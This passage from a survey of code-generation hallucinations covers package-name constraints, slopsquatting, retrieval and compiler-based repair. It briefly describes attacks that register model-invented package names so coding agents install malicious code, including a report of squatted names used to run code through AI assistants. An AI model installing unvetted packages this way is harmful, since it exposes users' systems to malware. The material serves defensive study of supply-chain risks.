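The researchers' example of an invented name is `google-protobuf`. Protocol Buffers is a format from Google for exchanging structured data. Python programs load it with `import google.protobuf`, but the package's name is `protobuf`, and a model can easily blend the two. Suppose the list held only three names: `google-auth`, which handles logging in to Google services, `protobuf`, and `requests`. With a made-up but realistic set of tokens, the constraint would work like this:

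| Written after `pip install` | Names still possible | Tokens allowed | Tokens refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | all three | `google`, `proto`, `requests` | `numpy` |
| `google` | `google-auth` | `-`, `-auth` | `-proto`, a space |
| `google-` | `google-auth` | `auth` | `proto` |
| `google-auth` | `google-auth` | a space, a new line | any letter |

If the model starts with `proto`, it can finish with `protobuf`, the right answer. But if it would otherwise write `google-protobuf`, it will probably start with `google`, and then the only name it can complete is `google-auth`. The command then installs a real package that has nothing to do with Protocol Buffers. The full list has many more names beginning with `google-`, but the model still can't reach `protobuf` from that prefix. The same weakness of masking led to `matrix_power` in the PyTorch example.

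### Zero invented packages

The researchers tested five open models with HFuzzer, a framework in which one model keeps writing new programming tasks to try to get another to name packages that don't exist. They ran each model for 1,000 iterations with the constraint and 1,000 without.

| Model | Invented packages, no constraint | Invented packages, PackMonitor | Packages named, no constraint | Packages named, PackMonitor |
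|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 0% | 1,847 | 1,648 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 0% | 1,004 | 1,514 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 0% | 553 | 529 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 0% | 1,623 | 1,526 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 0% | 1,979 | 1,938 |

The rate also fell to zero on the tasks from Spracklen and colleagues' 2024 study, where DeepSeek-Coder had invented 16.14% of its packages and CodeLlama 26.28%. Retrieval, self-correction and fine-tuning each left some invented names.

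The zero follows from the design, because if a test scores names against the same list that the decoder enforces, an invented name can appear only when the parser overlooks a command. The experiment therefore confirms that the software works. The same guarantee would hold for larger models, as long as the decoder can access their token probabilities.

It is less clear how useful the constrained commands are, because the researchers did not measure whether the named packages suited the tasks. Scores on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, stayed exactly the same. But those problems ask for a single function and rarely require installing anything, so the constraint had little chance to lower the scores.

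Under the constraint, CodeLlama named 50% more packages, while the other four models named 2% to 11% fewer. The increase may be due to different tasks in the two runs, since HFuzzer generates its tasks as it runs. Another possible explanation is that once the constraint steered the model to a name it would not otherwise have written, the model kept adding others. The larger CodeLlama did something similar under type constraints, when it kept appending legal calls to one expression.

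Once the model has written `pip install`, the grammar requires at least one package name. If the user asks for a tool that nobody has written, the model has to name an unrelated package, although the right answer would be that no such package exists. The model can avoid this by not starting the command, but the constraint doesn't make that more likely. Decoders that go back to earlier tokens, such as AprAD and AdapTrack, might do better, since they could remove the command.

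The model can still invent package names outside recognised commands. It can recommend `google-protobuf` in a sentence, import a module that doesn't exist, or put a false name in `requirements.txt`, where Python projects often list their dependencies. The researchers note that their evaluation doesn't cover such files, build-system configuration, or coding agents. These omissions are large, since only 7% of outputs in the 2024 study contained an installation command.

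The researchers' printed rule for commands is also narrower than real usage. It allows only names after `pip install`, not version numbers (`pandas==2.2`) or options such as `-r`, which installs everything listed in a file. A parser that followed the rule literally would reject valid commands.

### Stored lists and live lookups

A stored list of package names starts to go out of date as soon as it is saved. PackMonitor's list has 706,618 names, and Churilov puts PyPI at about 857,000 packages in July 2026, so a model limited to PackMonitor's list could not name at least 150,000 current packages.

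Models would rarely name most packages that are too new to appear on an old list, because they learn names from training data that is itself months or years old. When Churilov replaced old lists with live lookups, only about 4% of the mentions that the lists had marked as invented turned out to be packages that already existed. That share would probably be higher for a coding agent that reads current documentation.

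A live query to the registry avoids the problem, but it is hard to use during decoding. PyPI's lookup takes a complete name and returns either the package's details or an error, so a decoder can't use it to check whether `google-` begins a real package name. The decoder needs a stored copy of the whole list, which its operator can refresh every night. Live queries suit names that the model has finished writing.

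Live queries also depend on a network and on someone else's service. Churilov got no server errors or rate limits in 14,821 requests, but sent at most one request per second to each server. That is slow compared with the models in the PackMonitor study, which typically finished a whole answer in one to two and a half seconds. A tool that uses live queries also needs a rule for when the registry doesn't respond. Churilov recorded such cases as "unknown", and an installer could reasonably stop.

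An old package list can be safer than a live lookup. Trying to install an invented package does no direct damage if nobody has registered the name. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes a test in which a coding agent recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy`, and the installation failed because PyPI had no such package. The danger comes when somebody has registered the name, because a live lookup then approves it. A list saved before the registration still rejects it, but only until the next update. Updating the list less often therefore reduces exposure to new malicious packages but leaves out more new legitimate ones.

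### Slopsquatting

Security researchers call it slopsquatting when someone registers a package name because language models invent it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The attack is easy because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which invented names recur, and publish malicious code under them.

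Harmless trials have shown that people and machines install packages registered under invented names. According to the security company Aikido, the researcher Lanyado registered `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had invented, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the false installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

A later case involved coding agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name `react-codeshift` to a batch of 47 model-written instruction files for agents, added to a public project in October 2025. The name merges those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. By January 2026, 237 projects on GitHub contained it, most of them direct copies of the original. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. After a burst of automated scanning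 on the first day, the empty package still received one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

Real attacks are harder to document because a malicious package's name doesn't show how its author chose it. In October 2025, Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a group of 126 npm packages with over 86,000 downloads. Each package's own code was one line that printed "Hello, world!", but the package listed a dependency at a web address outside npm, and npm fetched and ran the code there during installation. One was named `unused-imports`, while the real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi Security argues that the names match what models invent, but it shows no model output containing them, and people also leave off prefixes like `eslint-plugin-`.

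The motive is also in doubt. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages from the same source. The packages' author then told them the purpose was to show companies their weaknesses. Koi Security had written that the code was stealing credentials, but Misal and Raj found no sign that it had taken any. They still object that the packages collected far more data than a demonstration needs and were not labelled as research. Such ambiguity is common. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, attributes 25% to 41% of those entering one public database between October 2024 and January 2025 to researchers seeking rewards.

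In August 2026, an attacker published hundreds of npm packages that install remote-control software. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counts more than 700 in 48 hours, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 in total. Despite its title, the OpenSourceMalware article leaves open whether the names came from a language model or a random generator.

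Churilov's study gives firmer evidence, because it recorded the invented names before anyone registered them. Of 2,282 names that five models had invented in April 2026, 25 had become real packages by 7 November, typically about three months after tracking began. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to developers who happened to choose the same name.

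Part of the list had been public by accident for six months, which let Churilov test whether publication attracts attackers. People registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones, though the test could have detected only a large effect.

Before the study, at least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had carried malware that the registries later deleted. npm had put placeholders under 13 of these names, so an existence check would still accept them. The registries do block some names before attackers can register them. Churilov had sent PyPI's security team more than a hundred names that all five models appeared to invent, and the team replied that its rules left 41 of them open to registration.

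About 1% of invented names therefore became real packages within six months. Even this small share is a risk, because models repeat the same false names to many users and an attacker needs only one popular name.

### Real packages that are wrong for the task

A package name that exists in the registry can still be the wrong one, even when no attacker is involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of names invented by models, and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`. A model may recommend it for extracting tables from PDF files, which is what `tabula-py` does, but `tabula` formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012.

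Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a checker for such cases. It looks up each name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier evaluates its metadata, such as how many people maintain it and whether it links to a GitHub project. They tested the checker on two open Llama models' answers to hand-written Python requests, about a third of which were designed to elicit false names. It flagged 179 of 823 names, and half of the flagged names existed on PyPI.

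That half probably includes many false alarms, because the checker reads import lines as well as installation commands. The standard way to load Pillow, an image library, is `from PIL import Image`, but PyPI also has a package called `pil`, and the checker flagged that name 36 times. The checker has a table that converts module names into package names, but uses it only when PyPI has no package with the module's name. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 54 are for six names (`pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`) that are correct in an import line. These names become dangerous when a person or an agent copies them into an installation command.

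Raj and Sahu limited the table because a checker that always translated `cv2` into `opencv-python`, the package that supplies that module, would approve `cv2` even after an attacker had registered a package with that name.

The number of maintainers and the GitHub link account for 82% of the weight in the classifier's decisions, and a hand-written rule using two features performed just as well. An attacker can fake both the maintainer count and the link. PhantomRaven's author used more than 50 npm accounts, and anyone can create a GitHub project to link to.

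### Age, origin and approved lists

Another defence is to refuse packages younger than a minimum age, in the hope that someone will detect malware before the limit passes. PhantomRaven shows how long that can take. When Misal and Raj published their findings on 10 March 2026, 81 of the 88 packages they reported were still on npm. The newest had been there for 20 days, so a two-week limit would have let all of them through by then. An age limit also doesn't help with `tabula`, which is older than most of the packages people want.

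Provenance is a signed record of which source project and build process produced a package. It helps a user confirm that a release came from the expected project, but when a model invents a package name, the user has no expected project to compare with the record. An attacker can also build a malicious package in their own project and get a genuine record for it.

Provenance has recently failed even for established packages. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a compromised npm package that carried valid provenance. About three weeks later, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) described a flaw in the system that lets projects publish to npm directly from their build process. Anyone who claimed a project's abandoned GitHub name could publish new versions of its packages. GitHub says it has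 fixed the flaw.

An allowlist, a list of packages that an organisation has approved, addresses both whether a package exists and whether it can be trusted. PackMonitor can enforce one instead of the full PyPI list, and the organisation can add its private packages. That matters because a model may invent a name that some company already uses internally. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) points out that an attacker who registers such names publicly may hit real internal ones by chance, and a lookup in the public registry would approve them. But a short list makes the forced choice worse. If the organisation hasn't approved `protobuf`, a constrained model that has begun an installation command must name something else.

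### Checks built into coding agents

GitHub has added dependency checks to coding agents, but they look for known threats rather than invented names. When an agent such as Claude or OpenAI Codex writes code in a project on GitHub, new dependencies are automatically compared with GitHub's database of security warnings, according to *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's Copilot agent already had this check. GitHub (2026) also offers a preview of a tool that agents can call when a user asks them to look for vulnerable dependencies.

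In July, GitHub announced in *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) that the database would add malware reports from another public collection. This makes the check more useful against names with a history of malware, such as the 23 that Churilov found. But the database won't match an invented name that nobody has registered or a malicious package that nobody has reported. This gap matters more for agents, which may install a package without a person reading its name. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers used squatted names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

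Raj and Sahu put their checker inside an agent that prompts the model again when the checker flags a name. On 300 requests, Llama 3.1 8B's first answer had no flagged names in 186 cases, and retrying fixed another 28. The agent passed the remaining failures to Llama 3.3 70B, which fixed only 14 of 85, possibly because related models produce the same false names. The other 72 cases ended with a warning not to install the flagged packages. Some of those warnings were presumably about correct import lines, but the agent could at least stop without recommending a package. PackMonitor's grammar doesn't allow that once a command has begun.

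## How much does it help to put the facts in the prompt?

Constrained decoding can stop a model from writing a name that doesn't exist, but it doesn't identify the right one. Retrieval is meant to help with that. Before the model starts writing, a program searches the project or a library's documentation for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities aren't available. The added text can show that a function exists, what it does and which arguments it takes.

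However, the model can ignore the added text. Adding text to the prompt changes the probability of each token, usually in favour of names that appear in the text, but it doesn't set any probability to zero as a constrainer does. An outdated name that appeared thousands of times in the training data may still be the most probable. Retrieval therefore can't guarantee that the invented names are gone, as Miranda-Pena and colleagues point out. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) instructs its model to follow the import statements and usage patterns from the documentation, but still compiles and checks the code before accepting it.

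### Searching for similar code

An early system, described by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, shows the basic procedure. To complete a line in the middle of a project, it works as follows:

1. It cuts every file in the project into overlapping windows of 20 lines, with a new window starting every 10 lines. These windows are the index.
2. It takes the last 20 lines before the cursor as the query.
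3. It scores each window by how much of its vocabulary it shares with the query. If *Q* and *C* are the sets of distinct tokens in the query and the window, the score is |*Q* ∩ *C*| / |*Q* ∪ *C*|, the number of tokens they share divided by the number that occur in either.
4. It puts up to ten of the best windows at the top of the prompt, each with its file path, and the unfinished code below them.

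This search finds code similar to what the developer has already written, but the model needs code similar to what comes next. RepoCoder therefore searches twice. The model writes a draft after the first search, and the second query combines the last 10 lines before the cursor with the first 10 lines of the draft. Even a draft with the wrong function name tends to contain words that occur near the right one.

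Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the bodies of 373 functions from six Python projects and ran the projects' own unit tests. With only the current file in the prompt, 23.3% of the functions passed. One search raised this to 38.3% and a second to 42.6%. The second round matched a version of the system whose query contained the opening lines of the correct answer, and more rounds brought no further gain. Searching with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, did no better than counting shared tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found that the method helps little in projects where few pieces of code resemble each other.

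*De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) uses the same idea specifically against invented names. Its index contains only the project's function signatures (each function's name, parameters and types), classes and attributes, not code windows. In the paper's running example, a model has to complete code that returns the documents most relevant to a keyword. The code already collects the matching documents, and the model's first draft sorts them by an attribute called `score`.

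The documents have no such attribute. A search based on the unfinished code finds `find_by_keyword`, which the code already uses. A search based on the draft finds `relevance(document, keyword)` in another file, because sorting by score is close in meaning to measuring relevance. With that signature in the prompt, the model calls `relevance`. Eghbali and Pradel mark the new version as correct, although it passes the two arguments in the wrong order. Both are strings, so a type checker wouldn't detect the swap.

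The measured gains were modest. CodeGen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was tested on tasks it had failed to complete exactly. It reproduced 8.3% of the API calls without retrieval, 11.6% after one search and 13.4% with drafts as search queries. The last figure is for the best of several completions, so extra attempts may account for part of the gain. The main weakness was the search. Eghbali and Pradel checked 20 tasks per model by hand, containing 22 to 25 API calls, and found that the prompt included the right reference for only two to six of those calls.

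### Following the code's own references

Static analysis can find the relevant definitions without relying on similar wording. Agrawal and colleagues' monitor enforces a list of valid attributes during decoding, whereas a retrieval system puts the same kind of list in the prompt.

*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2025) describes such a system, MARIN, built by Yujia Chen and Zhihan Jiang's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei. In one example, a Java program has to check whether a simulated character will react to an event. The method is called `willReact()`, but CodeLlama 7B wrote `getReact()`, the name that Java conventions would suggest, even with similar code from the project in its prompt. MARIN instead adds to the prompt the methods that are valid at that position, the functions that the unfinished code calls, and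 a skeleton of each imported file, which keeps the signatures but omits the function bodies.

In a pilot study on a Huawei project, four small open models invented 12.75% of their calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of their calls to the project's own functions. Listing valid functions in the prompt roughly halved the error rate for project calls, but the models still got 44% of them wrong.

MARIN combines the prompt with constrained decoding, which blocks any method name that its analysis of the project didn't find. On 416 tasks from recent Java projects, it cut the share of calls with invented elements by 73.56% compared with a prompt containing similar code. That comparison changes both the prompt and the decoding, so it doesn't show how much the better prompt contributed.

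Static analysis also has to stay current as the project changes. Using an index prepared in advance is faster than querying a language server each time, but *CodeNib* (2026) found that the two returned the same locations for only 705 of 940 requests (75%). Finding where a name is defined worked well enough for routine use in Go, Rust, C, C++ and Python, but finding every place that uses a name did so only in Go.

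### Which parts of the documentation help

For public libraries, the facts usually come from the documentation. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested which parts of it a model needs. They wrote 622 short Python tasks, each requiring a particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and checked whether the model's call fitted that function's signature. The model in this experiment was StarCoder2 3B, and the search for documentation always found the right page.

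| Text added to the prompt | Average tokens added | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.8% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.7% |
| Description of what it does | 79 | 53.2% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.8% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.8% |

The name and argument list alone gave nearly all the benefit at less than a tenth of the length. This makes sense because the test checks whether the arguments are legal and doesn't run the call.

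*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Jingyi Chen, Songqiang Chen and colleagues, 2025), which did run the code, at first seems to contradict this. It tested four models on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. The models were given the five best-matching documentation pages and asked to complete a program so that it produced a given output. With the pages, the average pass rate rose from 18% to 59% for Polars, a library for working with tables, and from 19% to 57% for Ibis, a tool for querying databases. The code example appeared to be the most valuable part of a page. Without examples, the pass rate of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fell from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%.

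However, the researchers had made each task from an example in the documentation, and the page in the prompt still contained that example, so the model could often copy the answer. They reran the test on 133 functions with an example that differed from the task. This example hurt DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a smaller model, which copied usage patterns that didn't fit. It solved 40.6% of the tasks without documentation, 69.2% with the full page and 79.7% with the example removed. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, removing the example made almost no difference (83.5% and 84.2%). The signature and description therefore seem to help reliably, while an example helps if it resembles the task.

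### When retrieval makes the code worse

A search can also return the wrong page. Jain and colleagues studied this by building a search that returned one document and was right exactly half the time. They also counted how often each function appears in a large public collection of code, to separate functions that models probably know from those they don't. The table gives GPT-4o's share of valid calls:

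| Appearances in public code | No documentation | Always one document | Document only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 100 | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.7% | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| 10 or fewer | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |

Documentation raised GPT-4o's score on calls to rare functions by nine points but lowered it by 39 points on common ones. When the prompt always included a document, the model scored close to 50% regardless of how common the function was, and the document was right about equally often. GPT-4o apparently followed whatever document it received, even when it would have written the correct call without one. The four open models in the same test lost less on common functions, between 18 and 26 points.

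The last column comes from a method that decides when to search. The model first drafts the call. The system retrieves documentation only if the function name in the draft isn't in the index of real functions, or if the model gave any token of the name a probability below 0.8. With GPT-4o, the system retrieved documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. Looking up the name takes less computation, but it misses drafts that call a real function incorrectly. Used alone with StarCoder2 3B, the lookup preserved performance on the common functions but scored ten points lower on the rare ones than retrieving every time. For deep-learning programs, *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) similarly works out which functions a task is likely to need before searching, then treats the candidates differently depending on whether they exist.

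Jingyi Chen and colleagues tested retrieval on less common libraries and on pandas, which every model knows well. On pandas, adding five retrieved pages to the prompt raised the average pass rate from 56% to 80%. The search put the right page among the five for most tasks. On the less common libraries, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 45% of tasks only with retrieval and about 4% only without it. When the right page was in the prompt, most failures came from the model following another retrieved page. In one case, the task needed `starts_with`, but the search also returned `ends_with` and the model used that. Jain and colleagues report that retrieval helps StarCoder2 3B on common functions only when the search is right more than 80% of the time.

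Code from the project can mislead a model in the same way. *RepoShapley* (2026) notes that a snippet may look relevant but contain a conflicting implementation, and that some snippets help only in combination with others, so they are hard to judge individually. *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* (2025) describes a filter that removes harmful snippets and improved results even when added to RepoCoder's second search.

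Old code from the same project is particularly hard to filter out because it looks right except for its date. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, collected 17 cases in which a Python project had changed the parameters of an internal function. They showed each model the old signature, the new one, both or neither, without indicating which was current. Given only the old signature, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote an obsolete call in 15 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. Without any snippet, neither model wrote an obsolete call, but only one of the 17 completions was right. With both signatures in the prompt, in either order, obsolete calls were much rarer than with the old one alone.

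The study is small, and its prompts included an instruction to rely on the snippets, so it doesn't show how often an outdated index causes errors in practice. It does suggest that getting the current definition into the prompt matters more than removing every old copy from the index.

### Documentation for the installed version

Libraries change their parameters too, and a developer often can't use the latest release. The model's main problem is then choosing between facts that were true of different versions, rather than missing a fact. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 328 problems about documented changes in 26 Python libraries. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. Each prompt names the version, and hidden tests run the program with that version installed.

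One problem asks for a violin plot, a chart that shows the shape of a distribution, in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini wrote

```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

The parameter `bw` was correct in earlier versions, but 0.13.0 replaces it with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The largest commercial models of early 2025 solved between 48% and 51% of such problems when they answered directly. Earlier work found a larger weakness. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on VersiCode, a benchmark with 2,207 library versions, than on standard tests. But Misra and colleagues point out that VersiCode mainly compares the text of the answer with a reference, so it may reject a correct program that is written differently.

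Misra and colleagues then retrieved three documents for each problem from a collection that held the relevant pages. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.0% to 56.7%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so a better search might raise the scores further. In a real project, a tool could look up the installed version and search only that version's pages.

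Searching the web was less useful. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1% of the problems directly and between 44.1% and 46.5% as an agent with a search tool. GPT-4o fell from 49.1% to between 24% and 34%. It still called the expected functions almost as often, so the agent software may have caused more of the loss than the search results did. Most of these agents improved once they could also run their code.

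Even a search that always finds the right page would leave many errors. *When LLMs Lag Behind* skipped the search step and gave 11 models the facts about 270 library changes newer than their training data. When the models got a short note about the change, 75% of the programs tried to follow it, and 43% of those ran. When the models also got the full documentation, the figures were 93% and 66%. Multiplying each pair of figures gives a rough overall success rate of 32% with the note alone and 62% with the documentation added. Asking the models to check their own code against the documentation raised the share that ran from 66% to about 74%.

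Modified functions were harder than new or replaced ones. A modified function keeps its name, so the model tends to use it the old way, whereas a replacement has a new name to copy. Documentation even reduced the number of working programs that two models produced for modified functions. With documentation, CodeLlama 13B attempted the change 119 times out of 128, up from 105, but only 17 of its programs ran, down from 44. GPT-4o mini's working programs fell from 94 to 87.

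The training data for all 11 models ends in 2023, and newer models may follow documentation more faithfully. But version conflicts haven't disappeared. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, VersionExec, which runs each program under an old and a new version of its libraries. Its designers tested the tasks on GPT-5.4 without any documentation and kept those sensitive to the version change.

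### Agents that search for themselves

In all these experiments, a fixed program chose what the model would see. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes a shift towards coding agents that make that choice themselves. An agent can search the project for a function's name, open the file that defines the function, read its signature and search again if the result doesn't help. It can also open the installed copy of a library, which is always the right version.

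Many agents search with `grep`, a command that finds exact text in files. *Better Call Grep* (2026) tested this on code completion by letting a model write its own search commands first. The method matched more of the correct names than five other retrieval systems, and each search took less than 0.02 seconds. Exact matching suits this job because the code needs the exact name, while an embedding may treat `getReact` and `willReact` as similar.

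Exact search is weaker when the agent doesn't know which word to look for. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, compared two ways of answering questions about a project. In one, the main agent sent a second agent to explore the files with `grep` and report back a summary. In the other, the main agent searched an index of embeddings. The index gave better answers at lower cost. The summaries are meant to keep irrelevant text out of the main agent's prompt, but the researchers suggest that this has a drawback. The test covered only questions that require no changes to the code, and the index has to be built in advance.

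Researchers still disagree about whether embeddings or grep works better for an agent that edits code. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) contrasts the better results of embeddings on search benchmarks with a 2025 report by Chen and Flaherty, who built an agent for fixing real software bugs and found that the lack of embeddings wasn't what limited it. An agent can recover from a poor search by trying another word, but a benchmark that scores a single search doesn't measure this.

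Another option is to train a model for the search alone. *CodeGrep* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning. It scored the files each method returned, giving more weight to leaving out irrelevant files than to finding every relevant one. The trained model reached a high score in 43% of cases, compared with 7% each for embeddings and BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

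## What do compilers and checkers catch once the code is written?

A model can write a false name even when the right one is in its prompt, so many systems also check the finished code. The usual method is a repair loop, which returns error messages to the model so that it can correct its program:

1. The model writes a complete program.
2. A compiler or another checker examines the program and either accepts it or returns error messages.
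3. If there are errors, the system adds the program and the messages to the original prompt.
4. The model edits the program or writes a new one, and the loop goes back to step 2. It ends when the checker accepts the program or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give an example in Rust. A function has to cut a header of fixed length from the front of a message and check whether the header starts with `HIGH`. With clearer variable names, the model's code is:

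```rust
let header = &message[..HEADER_LENGTH];
message.drain(..HEADER_LENGTH);
let urgent = header.starts_with("HIGH");
```

The `&` makes `header` a reference to part of `message` instead of a copy. The second line deletes that part and the third line then uses it, which Rust forbids. The compiler error points to all three lines, and the model fixes the first by making a copy with `message[..HEADER_LENGTH].to_string()`. A constrained decoder would have accepted the first two lines and could only have rejected a token on the third, when it was too late to change the first.

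### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler for a typed language, such as Rust | every name exists and the types fit | code that does the wrong thing |
| Type checker for Python | no conflict with the type information available | values whose type the checker can't work out |
| Language server | the same as the checker it runs on; it can also show where a name is defined and used | files it hasn't analysed yet |
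| Test run | the right results for the tested inputs, with the installed versions | lines that no test reaches |

Python needs separate checkers because it looks up attributes only when a line runs. The invented call `sales.first_rows(5)` causes no error until the program reaches it, so tests that never run that line won't catch it. The type checkers Mypy and Pyright look for such errors without running the code. Mypy relies mostly on types that programmers have written down, while Pyright infers more of them. Both can also read type stubs, which are files that list a library's functions and their types.

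Whether code compiles also depends on the compiler's settings. According to *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026), the share of C functions that compile can't be interpreted without knowing which version of the C standard the compiler applied.

### What Python checkers find

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran Mypy, Pyright and their library grammar on finished programs from six models. The type checkers flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs that crashed because they used a feature that doesn't exist, depending on the model and the task collection. The grammar, which they also used during decoding, flagged 6% to 20%. Mypy and the grammar did best on missing modules and imports, which a lookup can catch. Pyright was better at wrong attributes and types because it tracks each variable's type.

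Pyright also raised many false alarms on code from stronger models. Of the GPT-4 programs it flagged, 50% had no error on DS-1000, 57% on ODEX and 66% on BigCodeBench. For Granite 3B on DS-1000, 5% of the flagged programs had no error, partly because most of that model's programs were wrong.

The researchers also used OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, to predict whether each program would run. On DS-1000, it detected 73% of the faulty programs by Gemma2 2B and 43% of those by GPT-4. On BigCodeBench, it detected 11% of GPT-4's faulty programs, while Pyright detected 20%.

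These figures count a flag as a success even if it was unrelated to the crash. The researchers therefore reviewed by hand the same 600 failures they had used to assess the grammar, and judged whether a better static method could plausibly have caught each one.

Share of reviewed failures, in percent:

| Tasks | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable by static analysis in principle |
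|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

The gap between the last two columns is large, so better tools could catch much more than current ones do. The last column is a human judgement, although two people labelled a third of the cases and mostly agreed. On ODEX, it also overstates how many fabricated APIs a checker could catch, because many of the detectable failures were functions that never returned a value. Those are easy to detect but don't involve an invented name.

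Many of the misses come from incomplete type information. An earlier example was a model that passed number pairs to a function that picks at random from a one-dimensional list:

```python
np.random.choice([(3, 3), (3, 4)], samples, p=prob)
```

The function exists and accepts lists, but it rejects a list of pairs because that list has two dimensions. The type stub doesn't specify how many dimensions the list may have, so Mypy and Pyright can't catch the error. No static method can catch some other failures, which depend on the data the program will receive or come from unclear tasks or faulty tests.

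### From detection to repair

In the repair experiment, Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to fix the programs that had failed, either with or without a type checker's report. The table shows the results for a strong and a weak model.

| Tasks | Model | Runs: no repair | Runs: o3-mini alone | Runs: o3-mini with Pyright | Passes tests: no repair | Passes tests: o3-mini alone | Passes tests: o3-mini with Pyright |
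|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | GPT-4 | 76.8 | 85.3 | 82.1 | 47.7 | 49.3 | 48.7 |
| DS-1000 | Gemma2 2B | 47.2 | 77.9 | 57.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| ODEX | GPT-4 | 57.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 35.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| ODEX | Gemma2 2B | 49.4 | 69.4 | 56.1 | 23.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 |
| BigCodeBench | GPT-4 | 79.6 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma2 2B | 50.6 | 77.5 | 61.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 13.9 |

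Figures are percentages of all programs. Repair made more programs run in every row, but the number that passed their tests usually rose by much less. The large gains for Gemma2 2B partly reflect the ability of o3-mini, the much stronger model that rewrote the code.

The type checkers' reports seem to have added little. In 14 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, o3-mini produced more running programs without a checker than with either one. A plausible reason is that the checkers missed most of the errors or flagged the wrong thing, which led o3-mini away from the real fault.

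The researchers measured what share of the remaining failures involved an imaginary feature. This share fell for every model on DS-1000, but on BigCodeBench it barely fell for GPT-4, from 36.6% to between 34.5% and 36.4%. They conclude that imaginary features are hard to repair.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for BigCodeBench, because the total number of failures fell as well. Multiplying the share by the failure rate gives the percentage of all programs that still had an imaginary feature. For Gemma2 2B, that percentage fell from 22.2% to 15.6% with Pyright's reports and to 9.6% without them. For GPT-4, it fell from 7.5% to 6.8% with the reports and to 6.2% without them.

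Imaginary features persisted most clearly on ODEX. When o3-mini worked alone, the share of remaining failures with an imaginary feature rose from 24–31% to 47–51% for the three small models, more than the drop in failures can explain. Python stops at the first error, so fixing one may let the program run until it reaches an invented name further down.

### Constraining the repair

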